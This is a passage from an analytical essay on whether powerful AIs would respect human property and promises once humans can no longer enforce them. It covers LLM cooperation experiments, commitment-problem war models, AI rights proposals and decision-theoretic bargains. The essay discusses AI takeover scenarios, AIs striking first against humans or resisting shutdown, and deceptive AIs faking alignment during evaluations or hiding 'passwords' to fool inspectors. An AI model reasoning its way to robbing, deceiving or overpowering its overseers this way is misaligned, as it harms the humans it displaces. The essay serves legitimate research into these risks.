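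In populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving grew over the generations in three of five runs. The first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails when early generosity is below some threshold. GPT-4o populations became less generous in all five runs, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved and then collapsed. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and not at all among the Gemini agents. This fits the theory that judges need to know more than the last act, although the longer record may have helped simply by showing the agents how generous everyone else was.

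The experiment tested whether a norm of rewarding generous contemporaries could pass from one group of agents to the next. It didn't test reciprocity along a chain of generations, because the poorer agents disappeared at the end of each generation and no newcomer had to decide whether to spare a retired agent's property.

How much selection contributed is also uncertain. Vallinder and Hughes noted that new Claude agents may have tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they read, regardless of which agents survived. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, addressed this problem in a different experiment. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when the market rewarded it, and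 fell from 37% to 10% when the market charged for the length of answers. In a control where agents died and reproduced at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that change could have been chance, but it shows why a trend across generations is weak evidence of selection without such a control.

The 2024 ranking did not hold for newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated competition among the strategies. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas OpenAI's model came last in the 2024 experiment. When aggressive strategies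 started with a large majority and players sometimes made mistakes, the aggressive strategies usually won. Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts these results with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group. The strategies in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations faced the same opponent for 1,000 rounds, so they could retaliate directly, which obsolete humans could not.

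In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other ways to sustain cooperation. They told agents based on six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the agents scored 7 without any of these mechanisms. Binding contracts raised the score to 80, and repeated play with the same partner raised it to 59. A record of the partner's own past choices raised it to only 32. Adding what the partner's earlier partners had done, which an agent needs to recognize a justified refusal to cooperate, lowered it to 23.

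In theory, reputation with this extra information could have sustained full cooperation in all four games. The agents did punish partners who had defected in the previous round, defecting against them 80 to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Successors like these would give the first AI little reason to earn a good record.

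Zhu and colleagues had much better results with gossip. In their game, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, the four reasoning models they tested never gave anything. With gossip and no known end to the game, they gave between 69% and 100% of the time. When the game had a known end, they mostly stopped giving, as the theory predicts. They also gave less when future rewards counted for less. Some of the simpler chat models kept giving even when it didn't benefit them.

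The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but one result from Zhu and colleagues offers a clue. Cooperation dropped sharply when they replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1 and didn't tell agents which digit meant good. Agents may need to agree on what a record means as much as they need the record itself. Zhu and colleagues mostly ran one model at a time, while Tewolde and colleagues mixed several. A chain of AI generations would be more like the mixed groups, because each generation would have to interpret the verdicts of very different predecessors.

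*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* concludes that current language models are also too forgiving as judges to prevent exploitation reliably over the long run. An AI with forgiving successors would have less reason to honor humans, because its successors might spare it when it became obsolete, whatever it had done.

### What generations owe one another

Some philosophers defend a moral version of the chain that doesn't rely on punishment. Edmund Burke wrote in 1790 that society is a partnership among the living, the dead and those not yet born. Dees defends a modest form of this idea, in which reciprocity between generations is a kind of moral consistency. On this view, no generation should impose on another a duty it would not accept itself. Janna Thompson similarly argues that people who make demands on their successors must accept similar demands from their predecessors.

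By this argument, an AI that demands that later AIs respect its savings and contracts should respect those of humans. This duty would hold even if nobody could see what the AI did, or if its successors were sure to rob it anyway. But it would bind only an AI that cared about consistency. A paperclip maximizer could prefer that its successors leave it alone without claiming that they owed it anything. An AI could also escape the duty by making no demands on its successors.

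Thomas Paine objected to Burke that the dead and the unborn are two nonentities who can never meet, and asked what obligation could exist between them. Dees replies that we ordinarily think people can wrong the dead, for instance by spreading lies about them or by ignoring a grandmother's wish to be buried beside her husband. Janna Thompson holds that people have interests that extend beyond their lifetimes. Even if Paine is right, his objection applies mainly to carrying out the wishes of people who have died. It hardly affects the duty to honor humans, because the humans an AI had displaced would still be alive.

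Dees asks little of later generations regarding those wishes. They should consider a morally sound tradition carefully before they drop it, but they may drop it. They owe nothing to projects that have failed or were wrong from the start. Dees also thinks that generations that behave badly can expect less in return. Because people went on burning fossil fuels after the danger was clear, their descendants owe them less. This is the moral counterpart of the problem with the human record, though owing people less does not make it acceptable to rob them.

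Dees's partnership is also limited to the generations of one society, and Dees says that today's Americans do not belong to the same society as the native peoples of 1450. If conquerors start a new society, an AI that seized power could claim that it had never been humanity's partner. That would be harder to claim for AIs that had developed within human institutions and traded under human law.

Austin Chen makes a more personal case in *What We Owe the Past*. Chen imagines a conservationist who leaves a trust fund to save rainforests. By 2100, the grandchildren have spent it on wiping out nearly every species and covering the Earth with a few cute ones, such as puppies and pandas. Chen argues that readers who think this wrongs the conservationist should accept that they owe something to people before them. Even selfish people should agree, according to Chen, since everyone has a past self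 and will soon be one. At 17, Chen promised to attend Catholic mass every week. At 27, Chen was less sure about the church but still went at least 95% of the time, partly in the hope that an older Chen would keep the promises made at 27. Chen doesn't think the obligation is unlimited, and recommends looking for ways to meet it that require little sacrifice.

Several readers replied that we owe the past nothing. One argued that past selves provide information but can't give orders, and that the story of the conservationist works only because most readers already prefer rainforests. If the grandparent had loved cute animals and the grandchildren wanted biodiversity, few would object to the change. Another said that we owe future people the freedom to make choices we think are wrong. These are good objections to letting the dead direct the living, but they are much weaker against leaving living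 people their homes and savings, which takes away little of anyone's freedom.

A third reader could see a selfish reason to fulfill last wishes, since doing so would keep up a norm that might later benefit the person who followed it. But the reader doubted this would work, and thought it better to pursue one's own goals directly or persuade others to share them. That advice would help an obsolete AI more with its projects than with its property. It could finish some projects before it lost power and persuade its successors to continue others, but it would still need its savings to keep running.

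## Trust: what keeping faith with the powerless shows to others

Humans who expect to lose power to AI could ask for a promise while they still have something to bargain with. For instance, they might agree to let an AI run without an off switch if it guarantees to respect their property. But the AI would have to keep its promise after humans had lost the means to enforce it, which makes the promise hard to believe. For the same reason, an AI that keeps its word to people who can't punish it may give other agents unusually good evidence of how it will treat them.

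### Why a rising power's promise is hard to believe

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some bargain to a fight, but at least one of them would later have reason to break it, and nobody could stop that side from doing so. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that this can cause a war even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and want to avoid fighting. Before the First World War, for example, Russia might have wished to promise Austria and Germany that it would not push too hard in the Balkans once its army had grown. Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because Austria would have had to give way to a stronger Russia and Russia would therefore have pushed.

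A small example shows how the bargain fails. Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 units of resources in each of two periods. A war in the first period would destroy a fifth of the resources in both, and the winner would take the rest. Humans have a 70% chance of winning in the first period but only a 10% chance in the second. If they fight in the first, they can expect 112 units, which is 70% of the remaining 160. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the full 100 units in the first period. It has to give them only 8 in the second, because that is all they could expect from a war then. Peace is therefore worth at most 108 units to humans, so they attack in the first period.

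Both sides would have done better with a deal that gave humans 120 units and the AI 80, since the AI can expect only 48 from the war. The deal fails because the AI would owe humans 20 units when it could get away with giving them 8. If fighting destroyed a quarter of the resources instead of a fifth, war would be worth 105 units to humans and peace up to 107.5, so peace could hold. The danger is greatest when the shift in power is large and fast relative to what fighting would destroy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars in which each side wants to strike first, and wars over things that bring power, such as high ground.

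In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein expects this problem to be especially severe between humans and AI. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may improve even faster once they do AI research themselves. Some of the bargains that humans and AIs would most want would also shift power between them. An AI that accepted an off switch would be less able to insist on the rest of the deal. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, they would be less able to stop it from improving further.

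### Trade in place of a grand promise

Salib and Goldstein look for a way to avoid conflict between humans and AIs that doesn't require anyone to believe a promise of peace. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can either attack or ignore the other. An attack is any attempt to disempower the other side permanently, so it includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. If both sides ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

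Several obvious remedies fail in this game. Threatening a misaligned AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A contract not to attack is worthless, because no court would survive a successful attack to enforce it. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted helps only in some versions of the game. In one version, an AI with this right gets 1,500 instead of nothing when it obeys while humans exploit it, and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better than if they had left it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans would need more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything it gives the AI comes at their expense.

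Salib and Goldstein therefore propose replacing the single large bargain with a long series of small ones. Humans might sell an AI some computing power, and the AI might sell them a vaccine. Contract rights would let the AI sue a customer who didn't pay. It would also need property rights, so its owner couldn't confiscate the proceeds, and the right to sue for harm under tort law, so nobody could force it into a bad deal by threatening to destroy it. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

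This gets around a difficulty that Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a dead man can't retaliate. Trade can deter an attack without retaliation, because the attacker loses all the business it would have done with its victim. If that business is valuable enough, peace is better than even a successful ambush.

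The condition is harder to meet than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. With their figures, that is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. An AI that saw a 0.1% chance in each round that trade would end for good would value all future trade at 3,000, so it would do better to attack, however many rounds might follow. More valuable trades would make the condition easier to meet, so much depends on the value of what humans can sell.

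Even when trade is worth more than conquest, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could reduce this fear by granting AIs rights while AIs are still weak. Humans could exploit weak AIs with little risk, so sharing the gains with them would mean giving up something humans could safely take, which makes it a believable sign that they intend to cooperate. Here humans are the strong side keeping faith with the weak, and AIs judge from this whether humans can be trusted.

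### When humans have nothing to sell

Trade protects humans only while AIs want to buy something from them. Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after AIs become better at every job. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return, even if the lawyer could do it in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500. An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly hire humans for work it could do better itself. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, it would gain more by seizing the power supply and letting them starve.

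Salib and Goldstein also concede that an AI able to defeat humans with almost no losses would have little reason to hold back, and that rights might let a moderately powerful AI grow rich enough to become that strong. In that case, the rights would have delayed a war only to make it worse. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight.

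In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier AXRP episode, Daniel Filan pointed out that AIs might offer wages too low for humans to live on, or find that explaining a job to a human took more effort than the work was worth. He suggested that if both sides could see that AIs would eventually be strong enough to take everything, each might want to strike first. Salib agreed that a foreseeable end to useful trade could start the conflict immediately, and that both sides had to believe trade might continue indefinitely. Filan asked whether people should then avoid investigating how long trade would last. Salib thought it was probably still better to know, and said that the proposal was not a trick that would solve AI risk.

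In Assadi's argument, AIs respect human property to protect their own, whether or not anyone trades with humans. He also expects property rights to change what AIs want, whereas Salib and Goldstein treat the degree of alignment as fixed. If AIs could keep their wages, a company could recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to pay it back, so it would have a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment.

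Trust could protect humans even where fear of setting a precedent did not. An AI that betrayed humans might feel sure that nobody would ever rob it, and still find others less willing to lend to it or work with it. Its own record can affect how others deal with it even if, as one AI among millions, it can hardly affect whether robbery becomes normal. Because the AI itself could lose partners, trust could also restrain one that expected no successors, unless it was a singleton and needed no partners.

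### What a kept promise tells an onlooker

Filan argued that reputation accounts for much of the cooperation usually credited to contracts. After a thief took Filan's phone in Britain, going there to resolve the matter would have cost more than the phone was worth. Salib agreed that reputation matters, but said that without law it works best in small, close communities whose members deal with one another often, and that strangers making large deals also need courts.

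Courts might not be enough to enforce some of the deals AIs would want to make. An AI might ask another to look after its savings for a century, by which time the second AI could be far stronger and have great influence over the courts. The first AI needs to know whether the second keeps promises to those who can no longer enforce them, and how the second treated obsolete humans is evidence of that.

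Suppose there are 200 AIs, half of them reliable and half opportunists, and all have promised to leave humans their property. Reliable AIs keep the promise 90% of the time and opportunists 30%. Then 90 reliable AIs and 30 opportunists keep it, so an onlooker who sees an AI keep its promise should think it 75% likely to be reliable. Of the 80 AIs that break the promise, only 10 are reliable, so seeing an AI break it should lower the onlooker's estimate from 50% to 12.5%.

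A potential partner may need more than that. If an unreliable borrower would repay nothing, someone who lends 80 units hoping to get back 100 should want to be at least 80% sure of repayment. One kept promise to humans would not quite be enough, but a second, independent one would raise the estimate to 90%. An AI that had broken one promise would have to keep four others to reach 80%, because three would bring the estimate only to about 79%.

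Opportunists can work this out too, and they have a reason to keep the promise if looking reliable is rewarded. As more of them keep it, doing so shows less about an AI's character and earns less trust. In the table, an AI's benefit from trust is proportional to its estimated reliability. The last column shows how valuable complete trust must be, as a multiple of what an AI gives up by keeping the promise, for opportunists to settle at each rate of keeping it.

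| Opportunists who keep the promise | Estimate after a kept promise | Estimate after a broken one | Share of all AIs that honor humans | Value of complete trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.25 times the cost |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% | 60% | 1.6 times |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 75% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% | No value is enough |

When opportunists keep the promise as often as reliable AIs do, humans are safer than in any other row, but keeping it is no evidence that an AI is reliable. Trust alone can't produce that result, because opportunists would then gain no trust by keeping the promise. They would need another motive, such as fear of precedent. But trust can come close. If complete trust were worth ten times what they give up by keeping the promise, opportunists would keep it about 86% of the time. A ratio that high is possible if humans own very little compared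 with what AIs stand to gain from dealing with one another.

### Inspecting minds instead of records

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would need this kind of evidence. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a scenario in which an AI that humans can still shut down offers them a share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence. They advise humans to refuse. The AI probably wouldn't value promises for their own sake, and once humans couldn't punish it, it would have no practical reason to keep its word. Even if some AIs could bind themselves to their promises, humans couldn't tell which ones had.

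AIs might be able to tell whether other AIs will cooperate with them by reading their code. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work wrote programs that played a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. Another program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but it betrays certain "suckers". An AI like this could be completely dependable with its equals and still cheat humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with anyone who looks gullible.

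The better the inspection, the more this weakens the argument from trust, but an AI's record still matters until inspection is nearly conclusive. Using the same figures as before, if inspection alone made a partner 99% sure that an AI was reliable, learning that it had broken a promise to humans would lower the estimate only to about 93%. If inspection made the partner 80% sure, a broken promise would lower the estimate to about 36%, and a kept one would raise it to about 92%.

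Inspection may stay far from conclusive because neural networks are opaque, as Assadi points out. Even fully rational parties may also refuse to reveal what they can do, because the information could help a rival. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, and the model decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. An AI inspecting another would have to detect such pretense. FairBot has an easier task, since it looks for a proof about a short program in a simple game. Yudkowsky and Soares use proofs as a stand-in for more general reasoning and don't expect real AIs to rely on them.

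Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if two superintelligences jointly built a third to enforce their agreement, they could hand over power to it gradually. That would limit the harm from the kind of back door Assadi worries about if it became apparent early, but not from a flaw that stayed hidden until the enforcer controlled nearly everything. The honest party would then be as helpless as the humans in the two-period example. The builders would need some confidence in each other before they began, which might come partly from each other's records.

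### Reliable toward AIs only

Better records would not help humans if onlookers thought that treatment of humans was irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares made this point about theft in their comparison with a farmer and his hens, and it also applies to promises. Suppose two thirds of reliable AIs are reliable only toward other AIs, and keep promises to humans just 30% of the time, as opportunists do. A kept promise to a human then raises the estimated probability that an AI is reliable from 50% to only 62.5%, and a broken one lowers it to about 42%. If all reliable AIs were like this, other AIs could learn nothing about an AI's reliability from how it treated humans.

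History gives the objection some support. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans as playing the last round of a game, because the other side could no longer retaliate. Any damage those powers expected to their reputations did not stop them. The British East India Company helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal and soon became the effective ruler itself, yet it kept finding Indian allies. Onlookers may have cared little about the victims, or may have needed a powerful ally too much to turn one down. AIs with few possible partners could be in the same position.

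Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why human honor may be a poor guide to AI. The benefits of a good reputation come far in the future, so natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake. This would explain why people distrust a man who cheats a helpless stranger, since he seems to lack the dislike that would keep him from cheating them too. An AI that could calculate each case separately might cheat humans whenever it was safe and never cheat a useful partner.

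Onlookers need only a correlation between how the AI treats humans and how it will treat onlookers, which doesn't require the AI to have anything like human honor. An AI might keep all its agreements because a simple policy is easier for others to check than one with many exceptions. Its motive would be selfish, but it would still be dependable toward humans for as long as the policy benefited it.

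The policy might not last through an upgrade. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honorable people may keep their deals, but they expect this to fail in a superintelligence. They cautiously compare such an AI to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at age four. If they are right, this is a problem for AIs as well as humans, because a partner couldn't rely on anything an AI had done before its latest upgrade, and AIs that improved quickly would never have a useful record.

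### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could measure much of this in AI agents. They could have agents make promises to humans and to other AIs, some able to retaliate and some not, and see whether the agents that betray helpless humans also betray AIs as powerful as themselves. The results would replace the invented figures of 90% and 30%. Repeating the test after further training would show whether an agent's record still predicts its behavior after an upgrade. The agents would have to believe that the stakes were real, because opportunists have good reason to behave well when they know they are being tested.

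Testing whether inspection works would require a different experiment. One team could train models to keep promises until a particular opportunity arose, then mix them with honest models. AI inspectors with full access to the weights would try to pick out the dishonest ones. If they almost always succeeded, even against models built by a more capable team, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that AIs have little need for track records. If they often failed, an AI's past conduct would remain one of the few things others could judge it by, though partners would have to use that record more sensibly than the agents in the CoopEval experiments did.

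Even if equally capable AIs could inspect each other almost perfectly, a weaker AI might not be able to inspect a stronger one. The weaker AI would then be in the position of the gullible car buyer, and would want to deal only with stronger AIs that had kept faith with someone who couldn't check on them. The more business stronger AIs wanted to do with weaker ones, the more they would lose by having betrayed humans.

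## Updateless reasons to honor one's makers

An AI that could betray humans in complete secrecy would set no precedent and lose no trading partners by doing so, but it might still have a selfish reason to honor humans. Perhaps humans built it only because they predicted that it would honor them, or perhaps its successor will reason about it the way it reasons about humans. In either case, honoring humans now would not cause anything good to happen to the AI, so whether these are reasons at all depends on how a rational agent should choose, which philosophers disagree about.

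### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the act that will cause the best results, while one that follows evidential decision theory picks the act that is the best sign of good results, whether or not it causes them. An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best before it knew its own position. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory is closely related. An agent that follows it asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain answer everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

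The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a very good predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the predictor has already decided and the choice can't change what is in them. Evidential and updateless reasoners take only the closed box, and almost always leave with $1 million. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that many theorists have strong opinions about which theory is best here without naming an objective measure for ranking the theories.

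Parfit's hitchhiker shows how updateless reasoners differ from evidential ones. A driver will rescue a stranded traveler only if the driver predicts that the traveler will pay $1,000 once in town. A causal reasoner gains nothing by paying after the rescue. The driver foresees this and leaves, so the causal reasoner "dies in the desert", as *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* puts it. An evidential reasoner does no better, because a traveler who has reached town already knows about the rescue, and paying would give no further evidence of it. An updateless traveler would pay, so the driver offers the lift.

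The driver doesn't have to be a perfect judge. Suppose the traveler values survival at $1 million, and being someone who will pay raises the chance of rescue from 40% to 60%. The increase is worth $200,000 to the traveler, and paying costs $600 on average.

### The creation bargain

Humans could act like the driver and build an AI only if they predict that it will honor them once it is too strong to control. An AI that would rob them might then never exist.

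*You're in Newcomb's Box* described a similar bargain in 2011. A god called Prometheus looks through blueprints for human embryos and creates only the people he expects to take only one of two $100 boxes when they could take both. Anyone told they were created this way has to decide whether to give up $100. In the discussion that followed, one participant saw this as a way to make an AI want what its creators intended.

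Let *r* be the chance that the makers predict correctly, whichever kind of AI they are considering. Let *k* be the share of what it gains by existing that the AI would give up by honoring them. If the whole gain counts as 1, a policy of honoring is worth *r*(1 − *k*) to the AI, because it comes into existence with probability *r* and keeps 1 − *k*. A policy of robbing is worth 1 − *r*, because such an AI exists only if its makers misjudge it. Honoring is the better policy when

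*k* < (2*r* − 1)/*r*.

If *r* is 0.5, the makers are only guessing, and the AI should give up nothing. If *r* is 0.6, it should give up as much as a third. At 0.9, the limit is about 89%.

Makers may also build the AI regardless of what they predict, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. Suppose they do this with probability *u*, and otherwise build it only if they predict it will honor them. If *u* and *r* are both 0.9, an AI that would honor them has a 99% chance of existing, and one that would rob them has a 91% chance. Honoring them is then better for the AI only if it gives up less than about 8% of what it would get by robbing them. The table gives this limit on *k* for other values of *u* and *r*.

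| Chance that the makers build regardless, *u* | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12.5% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

In the first section's example, leaving humans alone cost the AI about 1% of all wealth, and carrying out their wishes cost about 10%. With *u* and *r* at 0.9, the AI should leave humans alone but refuse to carry out their wishes. Humans lose a great deal by rushing. Makers who are 90% accurate but almost certain to build anyway cannot ask for as much as makers who are 60% accurate and willing to stop half the time.

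The makers don't need superhuman foresight. In a variant from the same 2011 discussion, the predictor guesses each player's choice by looking up how the most similar past player chose. If similar players make the same choice 95% of the time, this works as well as a predictor that is right 95% of the time. Developers could likewise predict how a planned AI will behave from how earlier AIs of similar design behaved, although no earlier AI will have had the chance to take everything.

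### Makers who cannot tell

In 2022, Nate Soares argued that decision theory doesn't entitle humans to nice things from an AI that doesn't care about them. He was responding to suggestions that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. According to Soares, agents that follow functional decision theory cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. In Newcomb's problem, they take one box because its contents depend on what they will choose, and they would take both if someone filled the boxes without predicting their choice.

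Soares thinks that humans fill the boxes this way. Suppose the makers inspect an AI, don't fully understand it, and estimate a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe. On average they can expect a quarter of the universe, which may look better than waiting for a rival's AI, so they release it. But they would also have released a traitor that looked the same, so treachery doesn't make release less likely, and it doubles what the AI keeps. In the model, *r* is 0.5 or *u* is 1, and either value sets the limit on *k* to zero.

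Soares accepts that humans would probably approve aligned AIs more often than misaligned ones, but this general skill would not be enough to give an AI a reason to honor its makers. A particular AI will care whether its makers could tell from its own code that it would betray them, and would have acted on that. It can investigate this after it takes power by studying the makers and how they reached their decision. If they were looking in the wrong place, the AI can be nearly certain that its choice made no difference to their decision. Honoring only the makers who could really tell would require the AI to give up less than honoring all makers, and would do just as much to get it built.

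An AI whose makers could read its mind would have a reason to be readable, but according to Soares, it would have a stronger reason to look readable while planning to cheat. It might keep a password in some obscure part of its mind and cooperate only with those able to find it. A stronger AI would find the password and know that it could make a deal with the first AI. Humans would never notice the password, so the first AI would defect against them, as PrudentBot does against agents that cooperate unconditionally.

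Soares adds that people who could verify such a bargain could probably build an aligned AI, and so wouldn't need the bargain. A reader replied that it may be easier to check that code is safe than to write it. That seems right, but the bargain would then be useful only to makers who have nearly solved alignment and are willing to wait.

Another of Soares's obstacles matters less here. An AI that owed humans half the universe would need a more precise account of what they wanted done with it than an English phrase could give. This is a serious difficulty for carrying out human wishes, but an AI would need much less explanation to leave people their lives, homes and savings.

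### Asking for much less

The most important reply to Soares is that humans need only a tiny share of the universe. One critic agreed that decision theory won't get humans half of it, but thought a misaligned AI was fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want. Soares puts one star system at around 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so even a trillionth would be about a trillion star systems, far more than humans need to live on.

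The model supports this reply up to a point. If *u* is 0.9 and honoring the makers means giving up a millionth, their predictions have to be right only 50.0005% of the time. It would be surprising if humans could not beat a coin toss by that much when predicting an AI they had built.

Soares answers that the AI doesn't have to settle for an estimate made in advance. To keep one star system for paperclips, it would have to put the chance that its makers weren't just guessing below 10⁻²⁴, roughly the chance of 80 coins all landing heads. Soares expects that a superintelligence could become that sure if it used a star's worth of resources to study humans. This depends on the makers having had no ability at all to detect treachery. If they had even a slight ability, closer study would reveal that too. Soares also grants that an AI might give up its last star if that star did little for its goals.

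An AI could give humans a small share of the universe without honoring them, though. The critic who proposed such a share also warned that the AI might kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict, or because it was racing other AIs, and then offer the survivors a choice between death and being frozen. An AI that will eventually have 10²⁴ stars loses little by giving up a few. But sparing everyone on Earth early on, while humans can still get in its way, may delay it and make it less safe, and it may mind that much more than losing a few stars. An accurate estimate of *k* has to include the delay and the risk.

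Another reader pointed out that even makers who could read minds perfectly would face competition. Suppose a careful laboratory will release its paperclip AI only in return for half the universe, and a careless rival is about to release an AI that wants staples. The paperclip AI could refuse the deal and stay switched off if the staple AI would turn three quarters of the universe into paperclips in return. The paperclip AI would then get three quarters instead of half, and the staple AI would get a quarter instead of nothing. They could agree to this without communicating if each could predict the other. But the less humans ask for, the less an AI gains by refusing their deal. If the laboratory asked for only a millionth of the universe, the paperclip AI would have to risk its existence on the staple AI keeping its side of the deal, just to save that millionth.

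### Whether an AI already built should comply

Under the bargain, the AI would give something up in return for its existence, which it already has. A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* imagined that Prometheus created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over $1 million. The commenter would take the money. If Prometheus were right 99.99% of the time, thousands of people would mutilate themselves for each one who didn't, but the commenter would know which kind of person they were. Another participant argued that once you exist, no fact about how you came to exist can change that. The opposing view is that anyone who reasons this way would also take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and so would usually find the $1 million missing.

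Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. If the makers predict well, it was better for the AI to be the kind that honors them. But once an AI exists, it ends up with more if it robs them than if it honors them. An updateless agent acts on the first fact even after it knows the second.

It is unclear how far back an agent should go to judge its policies. A passage quoted in the discussion of Soares's argument treats it as obvious that an agent should commit to updateless choice from now on. It leaves open whether the agent should go back to a time before having thought about such arguments, or even to a state of ignorance about its own values or basic arithmetic. An AI that commits only from now on has no reason to repay its makers for building it, because they did so before it could commit to anything. But they usually have later decisions to make, such as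 whether to release the AI, connect it to other systems or give it more computing power. A commitment the AI makes today could affect all of these decisions, as long as the makers can detect it.

One participant in that discussion hoped that, under a fully developed updateless theory, an AI would choose as if it didn't yet know which agent it was. It might then give some weight to the possibility that it would turn out to be human, or to have human values. Another replied that by the time an AI could decide to reason this way, it would probably know what it valued and would have no incentive to ignore that knowledge. It is hard to see why an AI would start reasoning this way unless its makers had designed it to be that impartial.

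Makers could try to instill the disposition directly. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* describes situations like the hitchhiker's as filters that only certain minds get through, and applies this idea to successive generations. Genes pass from parents to children only if they produce parents who sacrifice a great deal to care for their young, so every living parent descends from a long line of parents who did. The essay argues that this is why people inherit some moral feelings, even when acting on them brings no future benefit.

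A commenter objected that none of this requires a new decision theory. Natural selection could have made people dislike breaking promises and lie poorly. The hitchhiker then pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money, and the driver can see this. Training an AI to value keeping its word would work the same way, even if the AI were a causal reasoner. But if the training succeeded, the AI would keep its word to humans because it valued doing so, and would no longer need a selfish argument. If the training failed, the argument from the bargain would still depend on the makers having noticed the failure.

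### Links between successive generations

The chain version of the argument concerns the AI's own future, so it avoids the question of whether to give something in return for a past benefit. An AI in the middle of a chain of generations considers robbing humans and expects a stronger successor to face the same choice about the AI. If the two reason alike, the AI's decision to rob humans would be evidence that the successor will rob the AI.

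In the generations game, honoring lowers the AI's payoff by 1, and being honored later is worth 5. The AI gives its weak period a weight of 0.5 and has an 80% chance of being overtaken. Suppose the chance that the successor honors the AI is higher by *m* if the AI honors humans than if it doesn't. The expected return on honoring is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 × *m*, or 2*m*, so *m* must be at least 0.5 to make up for the loss of 1. This would hold if, for example, the successor were 80% likely to honor an AI that honored humans and 30% likely to honor one that robbed them.

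A successor that reads the record and rewards good conduct could produce exactly the same percentages, but for a different reason. After Austin Chen's essay on what we owe the past, one reader suggested that respect for ancestors might rest on a kind of acausal negotiation. Another replied that it wasn't really acausal, because they wouldn't expect their treatment of their elders to affect how their children treated them if the children weren't watching. If an AI robbed humans and erased every trace, a link through the record would be gone, but a link through similar reasoning would be as strong as before. A successor with a completely alien design and a perfect archive would have only the link through the record.

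*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) gives a simple formal account of such links. An agent considering another strategy assumes that a similar agent will also switch with probability *b* and will otherwise keep its current strategy. If *b* is 0, this is ordinary game theory, in which each player switches alone. If *b* is 1, exact copies always choose whatever is best for all of them. In the chain, *m* has the same role as *b*.

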